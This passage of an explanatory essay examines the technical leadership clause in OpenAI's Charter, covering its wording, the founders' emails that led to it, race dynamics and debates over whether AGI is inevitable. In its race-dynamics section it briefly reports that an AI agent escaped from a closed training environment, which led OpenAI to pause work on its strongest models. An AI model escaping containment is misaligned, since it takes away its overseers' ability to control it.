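# Technical leadership as OpenAI's stated reason for building at the frontier of AI

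## OpenAI, its Charter and the technical leadership clause

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, a one-page statement of principles. There it argued for building advanced AI itself, because an organisation that only studied the technology, or campaigned about it, would have too little effect on how things turned out. At the time, OpenAI relied largely on donations. By March 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion.

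The OpenAI name now covers both a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) has a duty to advance its stated mission and to consider the interests of all its stakeholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's control rests on special rights to appoint and replace the Group's directors. The Foundation held only a 26% stake when the present structure took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board; *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of OpenAI, counts only two of the eleven who do not.

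OpenAI is one of three leading AI developers. The other two are Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, calls Google and Anthropic OpenAI's top competitors.

### What the Charter contains

OpenAI's Charter opens by stating the company's mission and defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on how much valuable work machines do better than people, regardless of how the machines work internally. OpenAI's *About* page uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The difference matters because one of the Charter's promises takes effect only when AGI is close, and people applying the two definitions could disagree by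 years about when that is.

OpenAI said it would try to build AGI, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, has similarly said that the mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, in which critics of the company's restructuring appealed to state attorneys general, cites his remark.

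OpenAI has worded its mission less consistently elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reviewed its tax filings year by year and found that those for 2016 and 2017 described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and added that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. A later version of the mission included the word "safely", which OpenAI has since removed.

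After the mission come four headings:

- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It names humanity as the party to which it owes its primary duty. It also expects to need "substantial resources", and undertakes to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.
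- **Long-term safety.** OpenAI commits to the research that would make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt it. A warning about racing and a promise to help a rival stand here too.
- **Technical leadership.** OpenAI explains why it has to build.
- **Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI undertakes to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research, though it already expected safety and security concerns to reduce this.

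### The clause, word by word

The technical leadership clause is a single sentence, in which OpenAI states that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be "effective at addressing AGI's impact on society", and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" for that purpose.

Being "on the cutting edge" is a weaker condition than being first. A developer whose best model trails the leader's by a few months could reasonably meet it, and several developers can meet it at once. It also leaves a company much more room to slow down than a requirement to lead would. The surrounding text is closer to a requirement to lead. The heading is "Technical leadership", and in the next sentence OpenAI says it will "strive to lead", though only in areas that fit its mission and expertise. Readers easily confuse the two conditions. The copy of OpenAI's Charter in AGORA, an archive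 of AI governance documents, has the same wording, but an annotation there summarises the passage as a commitment to "leading in technical AI capabilities".

The clause presents a place at the cutting edge as necessary for OpenAI to do enough about AGI's effects, but not as sufficient. It could be true even if OpenAI held such a place and changed very little. The clause also does not explain how capability turns into influence. An earlier mission page, from when OpenAI had a full-time staff of 60, came slightly closer, stating that being at the forefront would let it "influence the conditions under which AGI is created". This specified what OpenAI hoped to influence, but not how.

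The Charter's argument for technical leadership does not rely on profit or national rivalry, and the Charter names no country. OpenAI has since appealed to national rivalry, writing in a letter announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control that it wanted "democratic AI" to prevail over "authoritarian AI". That is a separate reason for building and needs separate support. Someone could think it vital that democracies stay ahead and still doubt that a safety-minded laboratory gains much influence by building powerful models, or the reverse.

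OpenAI wrote that advocacy "alone" would be insufficient, not that it was useless, so examples of advocacy that worked do not refute the clause. A critic has to show that advocacy and outside research could have done enough without help from a developer that shared their aims. The clause is most naturally read as committing OpenAI to both capability and advocacy, so a company that built frontier models while neglecting policy and safety work would be following only half of it.

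### Frontier, compute and the race

People in the field now usually call the cutting edge the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. A frontier lab is a developer that builds them. Because the term is relative, a lab whose models stop improving falls behind the frontier as soon as others move on. If every lab slowed down by the same amount, all of them would keep their places. The speed the clause requires therefore depends on the fastest serious competitor.

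Staying at the frontier takes compute, meaning the computing power that developers use to train and run models, together with the chips, data centres and electricity behind it. An AI model learns by adjusting a vast number of internal values until it does well on its training data. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute on more data generally become more capable, a pattern they call scaling. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's explanation from July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, that a sequence of ever more powerful systems "requires a lot of capital for computational power". Together, scaling and the technical leadership clause provide a standing argument for raising money, because influence requires a place at the frontier and the compute needed to stay there costs more and more.

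Technical leadership is relative, which also produces race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or take fewer precautions because its rivals might. Suppose two labs each have a model that could use six more months of testing. Each would wait if it knew the other would, but neither knows this, and a lab that waits alone may lose customers, researchers and its place at the frontier. So both release early, with less testing than they wanted. Even a lab that cares only about safety faces this pressure if it believes that its influence depends on its position, or that its rival is less careful.

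OpenAI's leaders have described such a pressure themselves. In November 2026 Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable their systems become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argued cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules. They added that OpenAI had suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an AI agent had escaped from a closed training environment.

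In the "Long-term safety" section of its 2018 Charter, just above the technical leadership heading, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned the late stages of AGI development could become a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore included a stop-and-assist clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

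That promise only partly reconciles the two passages. It applies only when another project is close to building AGI, and OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", with no outside judge of which projects count as value-aligned or how close they are. Until then, the Charter gives a reason to keep pace with the fastest developers and expresses concern about what happens when developers race, but it has no rule for choosing between them.

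If the technical leadership clause is sound for OpenAI, it is also sound for other safety-minded organisations, and each one that acts on it adds a competitor at the frontier. This tension is central to the dispute over OpenAI's strategy. A defender can answer that companies with fewer scruples would have built these systems anyway, so a careful lab that stays out loses influence without slowing anyone down. A critic can answer that the careful lab's own success persuades other companies that the rewards are real and near. Both answers depend on what would have happened if OpenAI had not been at the frontier, which the wording of the Charter cannot settle.

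### The principles of April 2026

Eight years after the Charter, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which keeps the mission and sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the Charter's technical leadership clause, the stop-and-assist clause and the warning about a competitive race.

The main danger OpenAI describes has changed as well. In 2018 it mentioned undue concentration of power only briefly and gave racing a paragraph. Altman opens with concentration, contrasting a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise online, describes the new text as more personal and conciliatory than the Charter but also more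 political. Remedies for concentration can aggravate racing, and vice versa, because having more competitors reduces concentration but quite possibly makes the race harder.

Some of the older thinking survives under "resilience", where Altman writes that no AI lab can secure a good future alone. He also defends iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models so that society can get used to each level of capability before the next arrives. This resembles the technical leadership clause, since a lab has to build capable models before it can release them. But it is an argument for gradual release, and would apply equally to a lab some way behind the leader. Altman also expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is the closest equivalent to the stop-and-assist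 clause, but he names no condition that would trigger it and doesn't promise to stop competing.

He gives a different reason for spending on compute. He concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributes both this and the building of data centres around the world to a belief in universal prosperity, in which cheap and plentiful AI makes everyone better off. He does not give influence over AGI as a reason. This makes it harder to judge how far the Charter's argument has guided the company. OpenAI's leaders sometimes cite the clause, sometimes reason in the same way without citing it, and sometimes, as here, give other reasons for a decision that the clause would also support. Only the first two are evidence that the Charter's reasoning influenced them.

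It is unclear whether the new principles replace the Charter. In them, Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, but he does not mention the Charter or explain why parts of it are missing. In a policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning Altman's list. Late that month, the Charter was still on the company's website. It contained the technical leadership clause, which the new principles lack, and its opening still said that it would guide OpenAI throughout the development of AGI.

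OpenAI still holds that it should keep building. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the November 2026 statement that proposed limits, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They point to scientific discovery, new businesses, medical treatments and national security. They also credit competition, which the Charter had presented only as a hazard, with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

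## Where the clause came from, 2015–2018

The technical leadership clause had its final wording by 2 April 2018. For three years before that, OpenAI's founders had argued in private over why they should build AI and who should control it. Much of what outsiders know about those arguments comes from a lawsuit that made many of the founders' emails public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, later brought the suit against the company and Altman. OpenAI published other emails in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, presents both sets of emails in date order.

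Litigants selected these documents, and the founders often talked by phone and in person. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not put fundraising or hardware plans in an email. The emails are therefore good evidence of what people argued but weaker evidence of what decided the matter.

### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator that would recruit many of the field's top 50 or so people. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-like rewards if the project worked. Musk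 replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

Besides inevitability, Altman's conclusion requires that Google would be a worse first builder than the alternative, which he took for granted, and that a new competitor would not make the contest more dangerous, which he did not mention. Musk had his own reasons for distrusting Google. In an interview that a reader quotes beneath the emails, he said OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not seemed to him to take AI safety seriously enough.

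A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. Altman also proposed holding back a letter on AI regulation until the lab was under way, when he could release it with a message beginning "now that we are doing this". Musk agreed to everything.

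The handling of that letter is the earliest trace of the clause's reasoning in the emails. Altman meant to speak about regulation as someone who was already building the technology, and presumably expected this to get him a better hearing, though he did not explain why building should come first. His 2015 argument otherwise differs from the clause, since he wanted to be first, ahead of a named rival, while the Charter requires only that OpenAI be at the cutting edge and names no rival.

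### A leading institution without shareholders

In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, whichever company did the work. Neutrality was partly a recruiting strategy. OpenAI already aimed to lead, and Brockman thought this approach was the best way to become "a leading research institution".

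Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment to avoid sounding "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to an account OpenAI published in March 2024, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

When they announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, the founders said they hoped there would be a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest once human-level AI came within reach. In drafts exchanged three days earlier, Musk and Altman had given more space to spreading AI technology as widely as possible so that a few people could not monopolise it. The two ideas are in tension, because it matters less who leads if everyone has the technology, whereas relying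 on a leading institution's restraint requires that institution to have something the others lack.

The nonprofit form was meant to make the restraint believable. The open letter "Not For Private Gain" argues that the founders chose it because they believed the public would suffer if a company with proprietary profit motives developed AGI. The founders were less united than the letter suggests. In November 2015, Musk told Altman that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

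The competition with Google began before the public had heard of OpenAI. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and asked permission to raise everyone's pay. The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", and he thought a DeepMind victory would be very bad news.

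### Openness gives way

Within a month, a correspondent challenged the idea of spreading the technology. On 2 January 2016 this person, whose name does not appear in the released copy of the message, told Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might well increase the danger, and pointed him to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had come from Google and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, summarised the worry. If AI goes through a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump to abilities far beyond people's, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

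Sutskever largely accepted this. He replied that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still right in the short term because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

In March 2016 Brockman prepared a gentler version for Wired, in which OpenAI would give away its research for now but might hold back something dangerous later. He still thought that many AI agents of similar ability could restrain a single bad actor.

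This exchange strengthened the case for being at the frontier. A lab that publishes everything can help the public even from some way behind, since others can build on what it releases. But if a lab may withhold its results, it is asking the public to rely on its judgement, which matters only if it has results worth withholding. Nobody drew that conclusion in the emails, but the Charter later expressed it in two neighbouring sections, the first committing OpenAI to the cutting edge and the second warning that it expects to publish less.

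### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, an outside funder, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, on reasoning very close to the clause (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The money came largely from Moskovitz, one of the five people on Altman's 2015 list, and his wife Cari Tuna. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, traces Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Many of OpenAI's safety staff were early adherents of the movement.

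OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on what the partnership would let it do, especially its chance to shape OpenAI's approach to safety.

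It wanted to be close to industry organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It counted OpenAI, DeepMind and possibly the start-up Vicarious among them. It thought such organisations would probably be essential for creating a setting for technical safety research, making that research respectable and shaping policy discussions if transformative AI looked near. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have "far more influence over how things play out" than groups that worked only on reducing risk and did not advance the state of the art.

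Open Philanthropy made the Charter's argument a year before the Charter, but made it conditional on AI arriving fairly soon. It was also deciding where a funder could gain influence given that OpenAI already existed. That is an easier question than whether a safety-minded group should start a frontier lab at all. Someone could think the board seat was worth $30 million and still wish OpenAI had never been founded.

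Other organisations worked from the premise that people could make progress on safety without building frontier systems. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the theory of keeping advanced AI under control. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records that Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of its grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, so it saw some value in work away from the frontier. It described much of its other AI grant-making as building a field that could respond to many possible futures, and it expected OpenAI to help build that field too.

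The size of the grant drew immediate criticism. By Hoffman's count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money was not significant to OpenAI, the lab must be getting something else, which he described as "buy-in for OpenAI as an AI safety and capacity venture". Open Philanthropy hoped that a frontier lab would lend legitimacy to safety work, while Hoffman thought the funder was making the lab itself look more legitimate. Both could be true, but the added legitimacy would help OpenAI even if its safety work achieved little.

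Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It said it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria. The ranking was not unusual, but a grant of this size called for a more independent one.

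The seat's effect is hard to establish. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but warns that any one director's counterfactual influence is difficult to identify. Another passage describes Altman as happy to have Open Philanthropy involved but relaxed about the prospect of a refusal. If so, the grant probably had little effect on whether OpenAI existed or reached the frontier.

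### What compute changed

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI mainly lacked ideas, which came from top people. Massive computer clusters were well worth having, he wrote, but less important. On that view, a nonprofit with gifted researchers could keep up with Google. By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published with a timeline of its dispute with Musk.

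Sutskever explained the change in his update of 12 June 2017. A big cluster used to let a lab run many experiments in parallel, but it could not make one large experiment run faster. Google's only advantage was that it could run more experiments, so a university group could still compete. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, making it about 100 times bigger than one machine could manage in similar time. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. If he was right, a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

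While training an AI to play the competitive video game Dota 2, OpenAI was learning how much computing power its research could require. Even in the simplified one-against-one version, each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores. Sutskever expected experiments on the full five-a-side game to be at least ten times larger.

A month later, in an email headed "The business of building AGI", he estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

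Sutskever also wrote that to be "in the business of building safe AGI", OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year, expand from 55 people to 200 by January 2020 and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough money, he wrote, it had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The phrase resembles the wording on OpenAI's early mission page about influencing the conditions under which AGI is created. Sutskever made a stronger version of the clause's argument, calling for a commanding lead and tying it directly to a request for capital.

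His urgency depended on forecasts, some of which were poor. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years, and thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might produce AGI if someone had the right algorithm. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. The case for scale did not need all of these forecasts to come true.

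In its March 2024 account, OpenAI says the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Emails from that summer give lower figures, with under $20 million for the proposed processors over the following year and a total hardware bill below $10 billion. The founders plainly came to think that compute would decide who could compete. It is less certain how early they understood what it would cost, and OpenAI had a reason to remember the larger figure because it was defending its decision to turn to investors.

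### The quarrel over control

Brockman and Sutskever were soon discussing a different legal structure with Musk. After a meeting on 13 July 2017, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. By 2017, national rivalry was thus one of the motives for building at scale, although the Charter would not mention it.

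On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's system beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step. Talks about a for-profit company followed. By late August, Brockman and Sutskever were considering initially raising $200 million to $1 billion, since the data centre alone might cost $100 million.

They disagreed with Musk mainly about power. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold more than half the shares. He proposed a board that would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Brockman and Sutskever had told Shivon Zilis, a go-between, that they would not accept any arrangement that might give one person absolute control of AGI.

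On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what control would mean if OpenAI succeeded. They said the lab's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", including one under DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead. They also had doubts about Altman and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The next morning, Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

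A lab at the frontier may well gain influence over AGI, but that influence belongs to whoever controls the lab. The letter raises this problem, which the clause does not address. Moving the influence from Google to OpenAI improves matters only if OpenAI's own leaders are better placed to use it or easier to restrain. Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had affected their decisions in the talks, which is a different reason for building from the one in the clause.

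After the for-profit plan fell through, the founders disagreed about how much they could raise in donations. Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. Altman also said that Karnofsky, who was annoyed by the for-profit plan, had possibly offered more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. He mentioned $100 million, but there was no firm commitment.

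### "Certain failure"

In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Members of the safety team objected, and Musk also turned against the idea. Then Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, sent him a chart showing how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, while the top universities had 20 to 30 each. The same day, 31 January, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

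A count of conference papers is weak evidence for that. Brockman said that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He thought there had been only two major demonstrations of working AI systems in the previous five years, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI. Musk was wrong about the outcome, since OpenAI did reach the frontier, but his argument about money was stronger.

Karpathy made that case more carefully in a message to Musk that evening, which *OpenAI Email Archives* gives in full. He wrote that "Working at the cutting edge of AI is unfortunately expensive". DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and Google could easily afford it. He argued that published algorithms could be copied quickly, so a lab that did open research without the scale to compete "might in fact be making things worse" by helping Google for free. Building a product would distract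 OpenAI from research and expose it to pressure from investors. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could fund it by selling self-driving vehicles.

In Karpathy's view, a small open lab that fears the leader is worse than useless, because its discoveries strengthen that leader. The Charter makes the milder claim that work away from the frontier is not enough. A lab that cannot keep up could instead stop publishing advances in capability and work on safety, an option Karpathy did not discuss.

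Musk forwarded the message and agreed that only Tesla gave OpenAI any hope of competing with Google, though he still thought the chance of counterbalancing Google was small. According to OpenAI, a merger would have brought an immediate billion-dollar budget, but OpenAI's team did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had warned in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission.

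Musk left on 20 February 2018. At a farewell meeting, he told staff to pursue the route they saw to raising billions a year and said he would develop advanced AI at Tesla. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's testimony at the 2026 trial that there were questions about funding and Musk's competing effort, and that people wondered whether Musk might seek revenge. In December 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant to Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed billions a year immediately "or forget it".

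### Drafting the Charter

Of the released emails, Brockman's reply to Musk on 31 January comes closest to a first sketch of the Charter. He called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and listed what it would take to keep it. He wrote that OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, because its "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". It should put more effort into safety and make clear that it was unwilling to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". It should also give governments trusted policy advice, provide a public good to researchers, and keep other developers honest by example.

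Most of this reappeared in the Charter within ten weeks. The duty to humanity is in nearly the same words, the refusal to race appears as the stop-and-assist clause, and the public goods are under "Cooperative orientation". The Charter omits the promise to try to stay a nonprofit. Brockman's email had no separate sentence on technical leadership, but it opened by asking for a major expansion of OpenAI, with custom chips and a huge data centre. He treated expansion and the moral high ground as parts of a single plan.

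On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a complete draft and said OpenAI intended to release it the following week. The draft already contained the technical leadership clause in its final wording. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. He had left the board by then and thought OpenAI had almost no chance of meeting the clause's condition.

OpenAI published the text later that month with small changes from the draft. The most important was to the definition of AGI, which in the draft covered most economically valuable "creative" work. Removing "creative" extended the definition to routine and physical work, which affects when the stop-and-assist clause would apply. So OpenAI was still revising the substance in the final week, but it did not change the leadership clause.

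These papers do not show who wrote the clause. OpenAI describes the Charter as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from "many people internal and external", but names none of them. Altman's covering note does not name an author either. The overlap with Brockman's email suggests that his thinking went into the text, but colleagues in a small office share phrases, and the overlap is weakest at the leadership clause. The released emails contain no debate over that clause. This is weak evidence that nobody objected, because Musk's correspondence is unlikely to include arguments among the staff after he had left.

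Outsiders saw a bigger change than OpenAI admitted to. The Next Web (2020) called the Charter a "realigned vision" in an article about Karen Hao's reporting for MIT Technology Review. Hao had spent three days at OpenAI's office and found a mismatch between what the company said in public and how it worked in private. The emails support a view of the Charter somewhere between OpenAI's and The Next Web's. The ambition to lead and the fear of concentrated power both date from 2015. But Altman had originally wanted to create the first general AI, and by 2018 OpenAI was prepared to count its mission as fulfilled if somebody else did.

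Fundraising continued alongside the drafting. On 25 March Zilis told Musk that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large corporations, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. By 23 April Altman had settled on shares with a fixed maximum return and wanted to begin the first round within four to six weeks. Zilis also reported that the Dota system was improving so sharply that some staff thought AGI might come sooner than they had expected. OpenAI published the Charter between those two updates, a year before it announced the company that would take the investors' money.

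## How a place at the frontier is supposed to turn into influence

OpenAI published the technical leadership clause without the reasoning behind it. Its leaders have since supplied many of the missing steps, usually in statements on other subjects that do not cite the clause. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not OpenAI does.
2. How well that turns out depends on choices that developers and governments make along the way.
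3. A developer at the frontier can influence those choices.
4. Nobody can influence them enough from outside, through policy and safety advocacy alone.
5. Therefore OpenAI must be at the frontier to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society.

This conclusion concerns effectiveness, so it does not establish that OpenAI should build anything. The case for building, like Altman's 2015 proposal, also assumes that OpenAI would use its influence better than whoever would otherwise have it, and that its presence does more good than the added competition does harm. A critic can accept the whole list and still reject either assumption.

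The first item is the counterfactual premise, a claim about what would have happened without OpenAI, and much of the argument depends on it. If a safety-minded group could prevent AGI, or delay it for decades, by campaigning instead of building it, advocacy might be enough.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

Altman asserted the premise to Musk in 2015 without defending it. OpenAI did not argue for it in the Charter either, though it assumed in the stop-and-assist clause that another project might build AGI first.

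The premise has a weak form, that somebody will build AGI eventually, and a strong form, that without OpenAI, somebody else would build it about as soon and no more carefully. The weak form is much easier to believe, but the case for building depends on something close to the strong one. If OpenAI's absence would have delayed AGI by five years, its influence has to be worth more than five years of extra preparation.

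Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, disputes that a valuable technology is bound to arrive on schedule. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have largely avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of people, without any explicit agreement and despite the competitive advantage. Some technologies are delayed because nobody tries hard to develop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939.

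Her examples count against the strong form more than the weak one. Cloning is the closest parallel, since rival countries held back from something useful, but it also provoked a moral disgust that AI has not. Penicillin may be a more informative example, because its development depended on a group willing to bet heavily on it. If the same was true of large AI models, OpenAI's arrival brought them about sooner.

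The best reply comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who opposes building AGI. Grace quotes his argument that the necessary chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. If the more careful labs backed off, he expects that Facebook's lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace answers that a year is worth having because it gives everyone more time to work on the problem, and public opinion and relations between countries can change a good deal in that time. They disagree more about the value of a delay than about whether somebody would build AGI.

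Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise a different objection, that people who act on the premise help to make it true. They write mainly about countries. A government that races persuades its rivals that restraint is hopeless, so they race too, and the premise becomes a "self-fulfilling prophecy". They argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

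The objection is somewhat weaker for companies. Google was already building AI in 2015 for its own reasons, and a decision by Altman and Musk to stay out would hardly have stopped it. The objection is stronger for companies that had not yet begun competing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race regardless. Grace considers that case in a simple model where two developers divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, AGI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. On these numbers, the other developer should put everything into safety, even though it gives up any chance of being first, because making the rival half safe is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system.

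Grace says her models probably aren't very good and that the answer depends on the assumptions. The most important assumption here is that a racing rival would use half of someone else's safety work. A defender of OpenAI can reply with the fourth step in the argument above, that rivals ignore research from people who don't build frontier systems. So even if AGI is coming anyway, the case for building depends on outsiders having little influence.

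Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. That supports the premise for a single lab today. But the signatories, who according to Fortune included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also asked the US government to help create a way to slow everyone down, which makes sense only if the overall pace can be chosen. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The company is now closer to saying that someone will build AGI anyway unless governments and labs coordinate.

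### Five routes

If the premise holds, there are five main ways a place at the frontier could give a developer influence over how AGI turns out.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Place required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Highly capable models, and people using them | Findings about how advanced AI fails and how to fix it | Near the front |
| Standing | A record of building such models | A hearing from governments and rivals | Near the front |
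| Resources | Models good enough to attract money and talent | Staff, customers and capital | Near the front |
| Slack | A lead over the nearest rival | Time for precautions | First, unless rivals also slow down |
| Control | AGI before anyone else has it | The first decisions about its use | First, probably by a wide margin |

The clause requires OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge", which is enough for knowledge, standing and resources. Slack and control usually require a lead over other developers. Someone who defends the clause by saying that OpenAI need not be first therefore cannot also rely on the time or power that being first would bring.

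### Knowledge

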